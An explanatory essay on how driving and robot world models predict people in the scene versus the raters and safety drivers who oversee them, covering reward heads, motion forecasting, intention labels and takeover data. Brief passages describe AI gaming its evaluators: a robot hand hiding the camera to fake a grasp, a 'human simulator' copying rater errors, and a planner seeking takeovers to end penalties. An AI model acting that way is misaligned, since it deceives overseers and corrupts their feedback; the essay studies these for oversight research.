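# Modeling humans in the environment versus modeling the humans who label and oversee

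## Two ways a model can predict people

World models are learned models that predict how a scene will change, usually given the actions of the system that uses them. Developers of self-driving cars and robots train them on recorded video, sensor readings and control signals. They use the predictions to choose actions, simulate test drives, or train a separate driving network. Streets, warehouses and homes have people in them, so a useful world model has to predict what people will do, such as whether a pedestrian will cross or a worker is about to reach for the same box as a robot.

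Other people help train the car's system by scoring recordings of its driving, marking which video frames were dangerous, or sitting in the driver's seat ready to grab the wheel. The system can learn to predict these people too, in which case it predicts their opinion of its own conduct. The two kinds of prediction are easy to confuse because they can share a network, a dataset and even a person, but they differ in what counts as a right answer.

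### What goes into a world model and what comes out

The term "world model" now covers everything from video predictors to networks that generate actions along with images, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out. The core case is simple enough. At each time step $t$ the system receives an observation $o_t$, say a camera image, and takes an action $a_t$. The history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the record up to that moment. The world model is then a probability distribution

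$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

which means: put in the last few seconds of driving and a candidate action such as "hold 40 km/h", and get out a spread of probabilities over what the camera will show next. Training this needs no human answers. The recording already contains the next image, and developers adjust the network's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to what actually came next.

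Predicting whole images takes a lot of computation, and most of each image is irrelevant to driving. Many world models therefore compress the history into a vector, the latent state $z_t$, and predict the next vector. Zhu warns against confusing this with the true state of the world. The latent state is a summary the network computes from its sensor data, whereas a street has a true state whether or not a camera records it. Predicting latent states well does not by itself make a model useful, because an encoder that turns every history into the same vector allows perfect prediction but discards all information about the street.

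Designers get numbers out of a latent state by attaching heads, which are small networks that each read the state and output one quantity. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained a system called Dreamer on more than 150 tasks. Dreamer has a head for the reward and a head for whether the episode continues, plus a decoder that reconstructs the input. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a miniature version, where the task is to land a simulated spacecraft. Eight numbers describe the lander, the latent state has 272, and separate heads output the physics, the leg contacts, the end of the episode and the reward.

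A reward is a number that scores how well the system did at one step, and the learning procedure adjusts the system's actions to maximize the total over time. In a video game, the game supplies the number. Zhu assumes a given reward function and notes in a footnote that designing one is a separate engineering problem. A real street has no built-in reward, so developers write a formula or ask people for labels. A label is a recorded answer attached to a piece of data, such as "dangerous" or "4 out of 5", and it can serve as the reward or as one input to it.

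Once the rewards are in the dataset, Dreamer treats them as one more thing to predict. If $z_t$ stands for its whole latent state and $c_t$ for the continue flag, the prediction part of its training loss is

$$-\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) \; - \; \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) \; - \; \ln p(c_t \mid z_t).$$

Each term is large when the network gave low probability to the data. Hafner and colleagues train all of this end to end, so a mistake about the reward changes both the reward head and the latent state it takes as input.

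That expression doesn't depend on where $r_t$ came from, and neither does the textbook definition that *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives, which lists a reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ next to the models of how states change and what the sensors register. The same reward head, with the same equation and architecture diagram, predicts a fact about the game if $r_t$ is a game score, and a person's verdict if $r_t$ is a number that the person typed after watching a clip.

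### The van at the crossing

For example, a car approaches a zebra crossing where a parked van half hides a pedestrian. The car holds its speed, and she stays at the kerb. Later, a rater who scores driving clips from 1 to 5 watches the front-camera video of the encounter.

When a car passes a woman who might step into the street, one model could predict the probability that she steps out in the next two seconds, and another could predict the score a rater will give the pass. To check the first prediction, one plays the rest of the recording to see whether she stepped out. To check the second, one looks up the score in the ratings database, and that score may have little to do with what happened in the street. A rater who never noticed the woman might give the pass a 5, while a stricter rater who saw her might give it a 2 because the car should have slowed, even though no harm resulted. Even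 a model that predicts pedestrians very well can't predict which of these raters will score the pass.

So there are two definitions, and they differ in their targets. Scene prediction is

$$p(\text{next observation} \mid \text{history}, \text{action}),$$

with people as moving parts of the scene. Judgment prediction is

$$p(\text{judgment} \mid \text{what the overseer saw}, \text{the instructions}, \text{the system's behavior}).$$

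The pedestrian is an environment human because her behavior is part of what the model has to forecast. The rater is an overseer, a person whose judgment of the system's conduct developers use to train, correct, stop or approve the system. A judgment model is any part of a system that predicts what an overseer would decide, what score they would give, or how they would correct the system.

Each condition in the second formula does work. The front camera shows half a woman, and an overhead replay would show all of her. Instructions to score passenger comfort will produce different numbers from instructions to score caution. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, make the dependence on what the overseer saw precise for the case where a person compares two recordings, $o$ and $o'$. The person forms a belief about what really happened in each, and prefers $o$ with probability

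$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar{G}(o) - \bar{G}(o'))\big),$$

where $\bar{G}(o)$ is the value that the person expects under that belief, $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the better-looking option, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The true course of events enters only through the recording. (They admit that real people do not choose this neatly, and they call the assumption an optimistic one.)

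Researchers work on both halves of the crossing, mostly separately. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) covers the scene half. Its network lays a grid of points 1.5 meters apart over the areas the car cannot see. For each point, it predicts whether a car, a bicycle, a pedestrian or nothing is there, which way it faces and where it will go. The right answers are the positions and paths of road users in a large driving dataset, not anyone's opinion of the car's driving. The *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) estimates only whether a partly hidden pedestrian means to cross, after filling in her missing motion.

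The clearest early example of a model that predicts human judgment is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and picked the one closer to a backflip. The algorithm fitted the reward function that best explained the picks, and about 900 picks were enough. In the accompanying videos of Atari games, a bar at the edge of the screen shows only the output of a judgment model, which is the predicted approval of a human evaluator at that moment.

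Not every component that grades driving is a judgment model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one foundation model that powers both a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, and a Critic, which gives feedback on driving quality. A critic is any model that scores the system's behavior for evaluation or training. If it computes its score from, say, the measured gap to the nearest pedestrian, it doesn't use an overseer's opinion. Waymo mentions "verifiable feedback signals" for its Critic and does not say that human ratings feed into it, so the post alone doesn't establish whether the Critic is a judgment model.

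Both ways of predicting people appear in an experiment by Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*. They simulated almost the same scene, with a van beside a zebra crossing and a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, and they needed rewards for recorded driving that had none. Their formula depends on a yes-or-no flag for danger. When the flag is on, the car loses points for speed near a pedestrian, in proportion to $v^2/d$ for speed $v$ and distance $d$ (with a small constant added to the denominator). When it is off, the car gains points in proportion to $v$. An automatic procedure set the flag from an image map of pedestrians, vehicles and crossings. For comparison, one human annotator set it by hand on 1,315 frames of real driving.

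The annotator and the procedure often disagreed. The annotator flagged 318 frames as unsafe, and the procedure agreed on only 28.9 percent. It also flagged 235 frames that the annotator had passed as safe. In one of those, the annotator missed a pedestrian who was crossing the road, almost completely hidden by a road sign. The procedure also made mistakes, including missing a pedestrian in plain view. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it used one annotator and little data, and it doesn't measure how often annotators in general miss people. But the hidden pedestrian is a real case of a label that didn't match what was on the street. The car was standing still in that frame, so both speed terms in the formula are zero and the mistake has no effect, but at 40 km/h it would have turned a penalty into a bonus.

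### One person, both roles

"Environment human" and "overseer" describe roles, and one person can hold both within a second. Pedestrians are therefore not always environment humans, nor are company employees always overseers.

The same person can be both part of the environment a model predicts and someone who evaluates the system. A world model with a cabin camera could forecast a safety driver's hand movements as it forecasts anything else that moves, but when she takes control, she is also judging the car's driving. A coworker who walks across a warehouse robot's path is part of the scene to predict, and he becomes an overseer when he presses the stop button because he dislikes what the robot is doing. A passenger who rates a ride was earlier a person on the kerb whom the car had to find. Chatbot users can also have both roles. Lang and colleagues point to people who give ChatGPT a thumbs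 up or down without having seen the web pages it drew on. The system is talking to these people, and they may also be supplying its training signal.

A person's role depends on how developers use their behavior. The pedestrian is still part of the environment when she shakes her head at the car. But if the company collects such gestures and trains on them as a sign of bad driving, she becomes an overseer, probably without knowing it.

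*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes assistance games, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. The human's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ depends on the state $s$ and the reward parameters $\theta$, so every human action is both an event in the environment and evidence about what the human wants.

The double role also makes the two definitions overlap. If the log records the stop button, a press is part of the next observation, so a model whose only target is $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ will learn to predict it. Scene prediction then includes some judgment prediction, even though the data contains no ratings. The main case is takeovers, in which an overseer seizes control or stops the system.

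### Absorbed bias, predicted output, represented beliefs

An engineer who finds traces of the raters in a trained driving system might say that the system "models its overseers," which could mean any of three things.

The simplest of them is absorbed bias. Suppose the annotators who flag dangerous frames tend to miss pedestrians behind vans. Developers train a hazard detector on those flags and treat its output as a fact about the street. The detector underestimates the hazard behind vans because its parameters now encode the annotators' blind spot. This can happen without any part of the network containing information about the annotators themselves.

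Output prediction is more specific. Some part of the system tracks what the overseer would score or do, by any method, including a very simple one. If clips with visible braking usually get a 4 and clips without it usually get a 3, a score head can predict scores quite well from brake use alone, with no internal quantity for what the rater noticed.

The line between these two is blurry. A hazard detector that developers fit to human flags is mathematically a model of $p(\text{flag} \mid \text{frame})$, so in a sense it also predicts an output. One workable test is whether the system represents the fact and the judgment as two quantities that can differ. A system that outputs "pedestrian behind the van, 70 percent" and also "expected score, 5" predicts the judgment separately from the fact. The hazard detector has only one number, which includes the annotators' error.

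The most demanding possibility is that the system represents the overseer as an agent with beliefs, and derives the score from what the rater could see, what she concluded and what she cares about. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, write this structure down. A stretch of behavior has features $\omega$, each present to a degree $\lambda(\omega)$. The evaluator believes them present to a degree $\epsilon(\omega)$, which may be different, and likes each one to a degree $R(\omega)$. What the behavior is worth to the evaluator, and the feedback that the evaluator gives, are then

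$$G = \sum_\omega \lambda(\omega)\,R(\omega), \qquad G_{\text{feedback}} = \sum_\omega \epsilon(\omega)\,R(\omega).$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers for the crossing, that "made progress" is worth $+1$ and "failed to slow for a pedestrian" is worth $-3$, so the pass is worth $1 - 3 = -2$. A rater who missed the woman has $\epsilon = 0$ for the second feature and reports $+1$. A system with this structure inside it could predict that the same rater would report $-2$ if given the overhead replay, but a head that had only learned about braking could not.

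Lang and Forré propose that developers deliberately build such belief models to correct for evaluators' mistakes. For example, OpenAI described a robot that put its hand between the camera and an object, so evaluators thought it had grasped the object. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can tell that the praise was for grasping and avoid rewarding the camera trick. The proposal is theoretical, and it leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces a belief model unintentionally.

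Behavior alone may not reveal which mechanism a network has. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine that developers take a model that predicts camera images and add a question-answering head trained on human answers. One possible head, the "direct translator", reads the answer off the predictor's own state. Another, the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two heads give identical answers wherever people answer correctly, so those training examples cannot distinguish them. Where people make mistakes, the data favor the simulator because it copies the mistakes. If someone was waiting behind the van and the rater would have missed her, the translator would answer that someone was there and the simulator would answer that no one was. The argument is a thought experiment about idealized reasoners, but what it shows about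 labels also applies to score heads and hazard detectors.

Researchers who present evidence about how a trained system models its overseers must therefore say whether it shows absorbed bias, output prediction or represented beliefs. Errors that match the annotators' errors show only absorbed bias. Accurate predicted scores on new clips, including clips where the score doesn't match what happened on the street, show output prediction. To show represented beliefs, an experimenter would have to keep the pass the same, change what the rater sees, ideally to a kind of view absent from the training data, and check that the predicted score changes the way the rater's beliefs would.

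Even clear evidence that a model represents a person's beliefs may concern someone in its environment rather than someone who labels its data or oversees it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a line of work on "people as sensors", in which a car that brakes sharply before a crossing is a hint that its driver has seen a pedestrian whom the system's own cameras cannot see. A network that draws this inference may well represent what the driver perceives, but it needs that information only to predict what will happen on the street.

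## Predicting pedestrians, drivers, coworkers and users

A car approaching the van must predict where the woman at the kerb will be in three seconds. Engineers call this motion forecasting, and its inputs and outputs are now fairly standard.

### Forecasting paths

A forecasting network usually works from tracks rather than raw video. A track lists one road user's recent positions, speeds, headings and box sizes, and its type, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". The network also takes in a map, which *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) represents as polygons that encode the road layout and traffic rules. It then outputs several possible future paths for one road user, each with a probability. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses a typical setup, with 323,557 driving sequences from Miami and Pittsburgh. The network receives two seconds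 of motion and predicts six possible paths for the next three seconds. The forecast counts as a miss if none of the six paths ends within 2 meters of where the road user actually ended up.

One path would not be enough. The woman may stay or step out, and the average of those two futures has her standing in the gutter, which is the least likely outcome of all. Many forecasters therefore describe the future as a weighted mixture of $K$ paths. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, write the standard loss for such a mixture as

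$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(y^{*(t)} \mid \hat y_k^{(t)}, \Sigma_k^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $y^{*(t)}$ is the recorded position at time $t$, $\hat y_k^{(t)}$ is the position on candidate path $k$, $\Sigma_k^{(t)}$ sets the spread around that position, and $\hat p_k$ is the candidate's weight. The loss is small when a heavily weighted candidate stays close to the recorded path.

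Training on this formula directly tends to pull all the candidates onto nearly the same path. Most developers instead use a "winner-take-all" loss, which adjusts only the candidate closest to the recorded path, along with the candidates' weights. Suppose the network gives 0.7 to "stays at the kerb" and 0.3 to "steps out", and the recording shows her staying. The weight on staying then adds $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ to the loss. It would add 2.30 if the network had given staying only 0.1.

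Wu and colleagues show that this shortcut distorts the probabilities. Where the derivative of the loss is zero, each candidate is the average of the recorded paths it wins, as in K-means clustering. When there are more candidates than real options, many near-identical candidates split the probability of a common option. If ten candidates predict that the pedestrian stays, at 0.07 each, and one predicts that she steps out, at 0.3, stepping out ranks first even though staying is more than twice as likely. Forecasters commonly start with 64 candidates and keep five or six. Keeping the top six here would raise the apparent chance of her stepping out from 30 to 46 percent, and the car might brake unnecessarily. Merging neighboring candidates, or recomputing the weights so that nearby candidates share credit for each recorded path, improved the forecasts without retraining.

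Both losses compare the network's weighted candidates with the recording, and neither uses an opinion of the car's driving.

### When other people react to the car

A forecast from past motion leaves out how other people would respond if the car did something different, which a simulator needs to predict. The woman may wait if the car speeds up and go if it slows. A neighboring driver may or may not make room for a lane change. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving world model designed for this problem. Given 13 video frames and a proposed path for the car, the model generates the next 4.8 seconds of video at ten frames a second, with the other road users responding to the car.

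Earlier video models either learned these responses indirectly, by being trained to get the images right, or needed an engineer to specify everyone's future path. ReactDrive puts a small forecaster inside the video generator. The forecaster has sixteen learned queries, which take the encoded frames and the car's proposed actions as input. Each query predicts one road user's position, velocity and probability of being validly tracked at each of the 48 future frames. A second network condenses the sixteen estimates into one vector per frame. The video generator then turns noise into images step by step, conditioned on these vectors, the past frames and the car's actions. The training loss is a sum of five terms. One compares the output with the recorded video in compressed form. The other four compare the forecaster's positions, velocities, final positions and validity estimates with the recorded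 tracks. Velocity gets half the weight of position, and validity gets a tenth. The video term also trains the forecaster, so its estimates have to be useful for generating the video as well as close to the recorded tracks.

This forecaster is cruder than the ones above in that it predicts a single response to each proposed action, even when a pedestrian could go either way. It also trains only on how people responded to what the car actually did. Any response it predicts to a lane change the car never made is therefore an extrapolation, and Wang and colleagues say their analysis does not establish that such predictions are correct.

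When the car follows its recorded path, Wang and colleagues can check the other road users against the recording. They compare ReactDrive with Cosmos3, the pretrained video model it builds on, and measure the average error in multiples of a vehicle's height in the image. ReactDrive lowers the error from 1.14 to 1.03 on Waymo's open dataset and from 0.98 to 0.73 on a second dataset, nuPlan. Without the inner forecaster, the error on the Waymo data returns to 1.14, so the forecaster seems to account for the improvement there. The measure covers only vehicles, not pedestrians. Adding 500 ReactDrive videos to a driving planner's training data also raised its score on a standard driving benchmark slightly, from 83.8 to 85.1, while adding 500 Cosmos3 videos left it at 83.8.

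On edited paths in the Waymo data, a detector flagged a possible collision in 0.26 percent of frames for ReactDrive and 0.47 percent for Cosmos3. It's hard to tell from these rates how realistic the simulations are, because a simulated city where everyone gives way would also have few collisions.

No recording shows how people would have responded to a maneuver that never happened, so Wang and colleagues asked human raters to judge the simulated reactions. Each of 34 raters received 20 pairs of videos, without knowing which model made which video. One video in each pair came from ReactDrive and the other from one of five competing models. In the 623 comparisons completed out of 680, raters preferred ReactDrive for other road users' reactions 96.0 percent of the time and for visual quality 91.8 percent of the time. These figures combine all five competitors, some of which were weak. DrivingWorld,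 for example, strayed from the requested path more than four times as far as Cosmos3 did. But ReactDrive lost only 25 comparisons on reactions. Even if all 25 losses were to Cosmos3, ReactDrive would have won roughly 80 percent of its comparisons with that model, assuming they made up about a fifth of the total.

These ratings were used to evaluate ReactDrive, not to train it. The raters watched videos from the finished model, and the training loss did not include their ratings. If the 623 judgments had been used in training, ReactDrive would have begun to learn what raters find believable, which can differ from what drivers do. Any human preferences that shaped Cosmos3, the model ReactDrive is built on, would still carry over because most of its parameters stayed frozen.

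Waymo announced a much larger system of this kind, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can replay a recorded encounter with a different driving action, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also set the behavior of other road users directly, in which case the model does not predict it. Waymo does not explain how the model learns unscripted reactions or how accurate they are.

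In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon asks where the ground truth is when "you have AI talking to AI", and Missy Cummings of George Mason University says that developers aren't doing enough testing. Waymo responded by citing its safety record on real roads, and its competitor Waabi cited a 99.7 percent "realism score", which compares how its robotaxi drives in simulation and in reality. Both responses describe how the car drives. A robotaxi could drive safely, and much the same in simulation and in reality, even if the simulated pedestrians didn't behave quite like real ones.

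### A driver who expects others to follow the rules

ReactDrive learns reactions from data without explicitly modeling why people react. Waymo and Delft University of Technology took the opposite approach with a model that Waymo calls the Reference Driver (ReD). It simulates a human driver's perception, expectations and decisions in the seconds before a crash. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

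The simulated driver's input is the size of the car ahead in its visual field and how fast that size is growing, not the distance to the car. It cannot detect growth slower than a threshold. From this input it forms a set of estimates of where the other car is and how that car will move. The estimates give more weight to lawful behavior, such as staying in lane, until the other car breaks a rule. The model then scores its current plan against goals such as avoiding collisions, keeping its speed and staying in lane. A bad score adds to a running total of "surprise", and once the total passes a threshold the model searches for a new plan.

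In one simulation, the car ahead starts braking at 0.8 seconds. The simulated driver perceives this at 1.4 seconds, accumulates enough surprise to replan at 2.0 seconds, and begins to slow at 2.2 seconds, after the time needed to move a foot between pedals. The total response time is 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to fit human data on two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right on red into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. Like those people, the model often crashed when the other car never stopped at the line. When the researchers removed the expectation that other drivers obey the rules, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash. If the rest of the model is right, this is good evidence that people crash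 in this situation partly because they trust other drivers. However, the simulations include only one other vehicle, which does not react to the simulated driver.

Waymo uses ReD as a benchmark for its own cars' ability to avoid crashes. Although ReD helps grade the system, it predicts what a driver would do in a conflict, not how a person would judge the car's driving, and Waymo says it does not rely on human annotations. Somebody at Waymo still has to decide that "careful and competent" driving is the right standard, and ReD doesn't predict that decision.

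### What the pedestrian has seen

Two pedestrians can have the same position and speed and do different things because one has seen the car and the other hasn't. Suppose a woman who has seen it steps out 5 percent of the time, and one who hasn't steps out 60 percent of the time. If there is an 80 percent chance that she has seen the car, the probability that she steps out is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.16.$$

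If the camera shows her looking at a phone and the chance drops to 20 percent, the same sum gives 0.49. These numbers are also invented. A forecaster can't make this distinction from her track alone, but it might with an image of her head. It wouldn't need to represent her beliefs, only to learn that people with bowed heads step out more often.

A pedestrian's decision to cross also depends on what she expects the car to do. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) found in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* that a network's average precision at predicting crossings fell from 95 percent when the car was stationary to 16 percent when it was moving at more than 30 km/h. They point to image distortion from the car's motion and to the negotiation between pedestrian and driver. The rarity of crossings in front of fast cars probably contributes too, because average precision tends to fall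 as an event gets rarer, and pedestrians crossed in 79 percent of the stationary samples but under 4 percent of the fast ones.

Robots that work beside people face the same problem at closer range. They use recorded arm and body positions instead of road tracks, and need to predict, for example, whether a coworker will reach for the box that the robot is about to lift. A software assistant needs to predict the user's next click, edit or message. The assistance games of the previous section fit both cases, because a person's actions in them depend on the situation and the person's goal. A coworker who wants the box on the top shelf will move differently from one who wants it on the truck, and his first step may show which he wants. Users add a complication, because their next message may be a complaint about the assistant's last answer, so a model that predicts messages will also predict complaints.

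### Why recorded motion does not reward predicting raters

A model trained to predict motion has no reason to learn about the people who will later score the car. Let $x$ be everything the model receives, $y$ what happens next, and $\rho$ the habits of some future rater, such as strictness or a tendency to miss people behind vans. Training minimizes the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The rater's habits could lower this loss only if they helped to predict $y$. A rater who watches the recording a week later has no effect on what happened in the street, so

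$$p(y \mid x, \rho) = p(y \mid x).$$

A network that devoted some of its capacity to $\rho$ would gain nothing by it.

The argument holds only if the data contain no judgments, either as scores or through the choice of which recordings to keep. If developers discard every clip that a reviewer considered badly driven, the remaining recordings overrepresent what that reviewer liked, so modeling the reviewer's taste helps to predict $y$. The overseer must also not affect the recorded events. If a safety driver grabs the wheel, she changes the recorded motion, and a model can then predict that motion better by predicting her.

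The conclusion is only about what training rewards, and the network may learn more than that. A network that forecasts near misses well has already computed much of what a score head would need, because raters care about near misses. A pretrained backbone may also contain knowledge of human opinion from its earlier training.

### When onlookers supply the pedestrian's intention

One popular kind of pedestrian model fails the first condition because it predicts what a pedestrian wants, which no camera can record. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *PIE*, considered true labels infeasible because someone would have to interview people on the street, so they asked onlookers instead.

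Rasouli and colleagues built their dataset from over six hours of driving in downtown Toronto. For each of 1,842 pedestrians, they cut a clip of about three seconds that ended before the person crossed or the car arrived, and marked the person with a red arrow. Viewers answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-step scale. Five people in a laboratory watched every clip, and online workers supplied ten more answers for each. The researchers averaged the answers, rounded the average to yes or no, and trained a network to predict the result. The reported accuracy of 79 percent therefore measures how often the network agreed with the viewers' averaged judgment.

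The onlookers agreed well with one another. The reliability coefficient, for which 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, but both figures describe the average of a whole group. The standard Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a group's reliability to that of one member, gives about 0.87 for a single laboratory viewer and 0.57 for a single online worker. Averaging removes much of that individual noise, but not a mistake that everyone makes, such as thinking that a person at a bus stop is about to cross.

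Actual crossings provide a partial check on the onlookers' judgments. Of the 514 pedestrians who crossed in front of the car, the onlookers missed the intention of only two. But they also attributed an intention to cross to 898 people who did not cross. (The counts on York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page differ slightly.) Some of those people surely wanted to cross and were waiting for a gap, but others may never have wanted to, and we can't tell from the recording which were which. The labels do carry some information about what pedestrians do, since Rasouli and colleagues predicted pedestrians' paths better when they added the estimated intention to observed motion.

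So the network has the form of a judgment model, but the onlookers it models are not overseers, because they judge a pedestrian rather than the car's conduct. Developers want to model the pedestrian, but the data trains the network to model the people who watched her.

Rasouli and Kotseruba later wrote that the labels are "not ground truth per se". They trained four networks on intention and on actual crossing as separate tasks. The networks that relied more on images of the pedestrian tended to be better at telling intentions apart, while those that relied on motion were better at predicting crossing. Posture and head direction may reveal what a person wants, or they may just be the cues onlookers use to guess, and the labels fit both explanations. The best network matched the intention label on 76 percent of test samples, while always answering "wants to cross" would have matched 75 percent.

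Other datasets record more of the annotators' reasoning. For *PSI* (2021), 74 annotators each watched at least 45 videos, judged frame by frame whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, and explained their answers. This question is narrower than PIE's, which is whether the pedestrian wants to cross the street, so the same person could get a yes in one dataset and a no in the other. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds reasons to PIE itself, which annotators chose from a list with entries such as "Pedestrian intends to cross since ego-vehicle speed is slow". A network trained on these choices can output explanations that read like the pedestrian's own thoughts, although no pedestrian supplied them.

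## Takeovers: when the supervisor appears in the recorded data

A safety driver is in the car as it nears the parked van. She sees the woman at the kerb lean forward, doubts that the car will slow, and brakes. The camera and the speed record show a car that stopped for a pedestrian. Unless the log also records who braked, the car appears to have stopped on its own.

Companies collect much of their real-world driving and robot data while a human supervisor is ready to take over. Developers can leave a takeover in the log as ordinary motion, end the recording at that point, or label it. In each case, the model learns something about the supervisor, even if nobody intended that.

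### What the log leaves out

Suppose the car approaches the crossing 1,000 times and would crash in 100 of them without its safety driver. The driver brakes in time to prevent 95 of those crashes and never intervenes otherwise, so the log contains five crashes. A model fitted to the log predicts a crash in 0.5 percent of approaches, but the car would crash in 10 percent without the driver.

The obvious repair is to throw out the runs with a takeover, since they don't show the car's own driving to the end. That leaves 905 runs with the same five crashes, or 0.55 percent. Filtering barely changes the answer because the driver did not choose her takeovers at random. She stepped in on the dangerous approaches, so the remaining runs are the ones that were safe anyway, plus the five she missed. In symbols,

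$$P(\text{crash alone}) = P(\text{no takeover})\,P(\text{crash} \mid \text{no takeover}) + P(\text{takeover})\,P(\text{crash alone} \mid \text{takeover}),$$

which here is $0.905 \times 0.0055 + 0.095 \times 1 = 0.10$.

The log contains every number on the right except the last one, the probability that the car would have crashed in the runs where the driver stepped in. Filtering out those runs means assuming that this probability is 0.55 percent, the same as in the other runs. Counting every takeover as a crash means assuming it is 100 percent, which is correct here only because this driver never brakes unnecessarily. If she also took over in 50 harmless approaches, the count would be 150 failures, or 15 percent, and the model would be predicting her caution as well as the car's driving.

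A world model's error also depends on what the log stores as the action. If the log stores the car's plan, "hold 40 km/h" is followed by a safe stop in 95 of the 100 dangerous approaches. The model then learns that holding speed there is fairly safe, because it is in effect predicting that the safety driver will brake. If the log instead stores whatever command reached the brakes, the model can learn that braking stops the car and holding speed does not, but it has only five crashes to learn from. The driver may also see dangers that the camera misses, so the runs in which nobody braked tend to be those in which she saw no danger, which makes holding speed look safer than it is.

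Engineers can estimate the missing probability by simulating what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. They restore the scene as it was just before the takeover, let the car's software keep driving, and count how often it crashes. The estimate then depends on how the car and the pedestrian move, not on how nervous the driver was. But its accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrian reacts to a car that doesn't stop. A world model trained on the supervised log can't be trusted to simulate this, because it may have learned that the car always stops in such scenes.

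Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test for a different purpose in *Improving While Deployed*. Production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai record 60 seconds around every takeover, including the plans the software was proposing. From takeovers held back from training, the researchers reconstructed 596 scenes in a simulator that renders what the cameras and lidar would register wherever the car goes. The original driving model, with nobody to correct it, passed automated checks for collisions and invalid plans in 70.87 percent of the usable scenes.

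Taken at face value, that puts the missing probability nearer 0.3 than 1 for these scenes. The measurement is imperfect. The other road users in the simulator repeat their recorded movements, some of which may have been responses to the human's driving. A car can also miss its turn and still pass a collision check. But the result suggests that counting every takeover as a crash would badly overstate the danger.

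### When a takeover ends the episode

Some early work on learning from interventions ended the run when the supervisor took over. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues trained a car to follow a lane, rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took control.

In a world model like Dreamer, one head predicts whether the episode will end. If every takeover ends an episode, that head learns the probability that the overseer will let the system continue, which makes it a judgment model.

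The rewards determine how the system uses this prediction. If the car earns a point per meter, it loses the points for the remaining meters when a takeover happens, so it learns to avoid takeovers. If it loses a point per second until it arrives, a takeover ends the losses. With 30 seconds to go, driving on is worth $-30$ and an immediate takeover is worth 0, so a planner that maximizes the total would try to trigger a takeover. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty for takeovers, which is a way of labeling them.

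### Labeling the seconds before a takeover

William Saunders and colleagues used such labels in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked its disastrous actions. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the blocking so that the person could eventually stop watching.

People usually take over from a robot after something has started to go wrong, so the label has to cover the moments before they step in. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, labeled data this way for Sirius-Fleet, a system for robot arms that do household tasks such as turning on a faucet. They trained its world model to reconstruct camera images and predict the next latent states, then froze it, so the operators' judgments never change how it predicts the scene.

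For each task, a small classifier classifies the latent state as normal running, failure or human control. The failure examples are the stretches of recording just before a person intervened, regardless of what was happening in them. While the robot works, the world model samples several possible futures, the classifier scores each one, and the system calls a person if the average failure score is too high. A separate detector calls a person when the scene looks unfamiliar.

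The classifier's failure predictions therefore mean something closer to "an operator would step in soon". Liu and colleagues intend this, and they refit the classifier after each round on the latest interventions so that it follows the operators' current sense of risk. But the labels also depend on the earlier detectors. People watched everything in the first of three rounds, but in the next two they watched only when the system called them. If both detectors miss some kind of error, nobody intervenes, and the next classifier trains on recordings in which that error is labeled as normal operation.

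The system worked well by its own measure, succeeding more than 95 percent of the time in simulation and on real robots when people helped as called. The robots' success rate without help also rose over the three rounds, by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent in reality. Only five operators took part, so the classifier may have learned what those five people tend to worry about.

The moment of takeover is a poor boundary between bad and good behavior if the person needs time to adjust. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, addresses an extreme case, in which an operator wearing a headset takes over a humanoid robot by moving their own body. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the robot's hands back. *ROVE* therefore splits each recording into the robot's own run, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It subtracts one point for each step and applies a 500-point penalty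 at the end of the adaptation, not at the moment of takeover. A model that predicts future reward will then rate the operator's fumbling as badly as the robot's mistake, and only the recovery as good.

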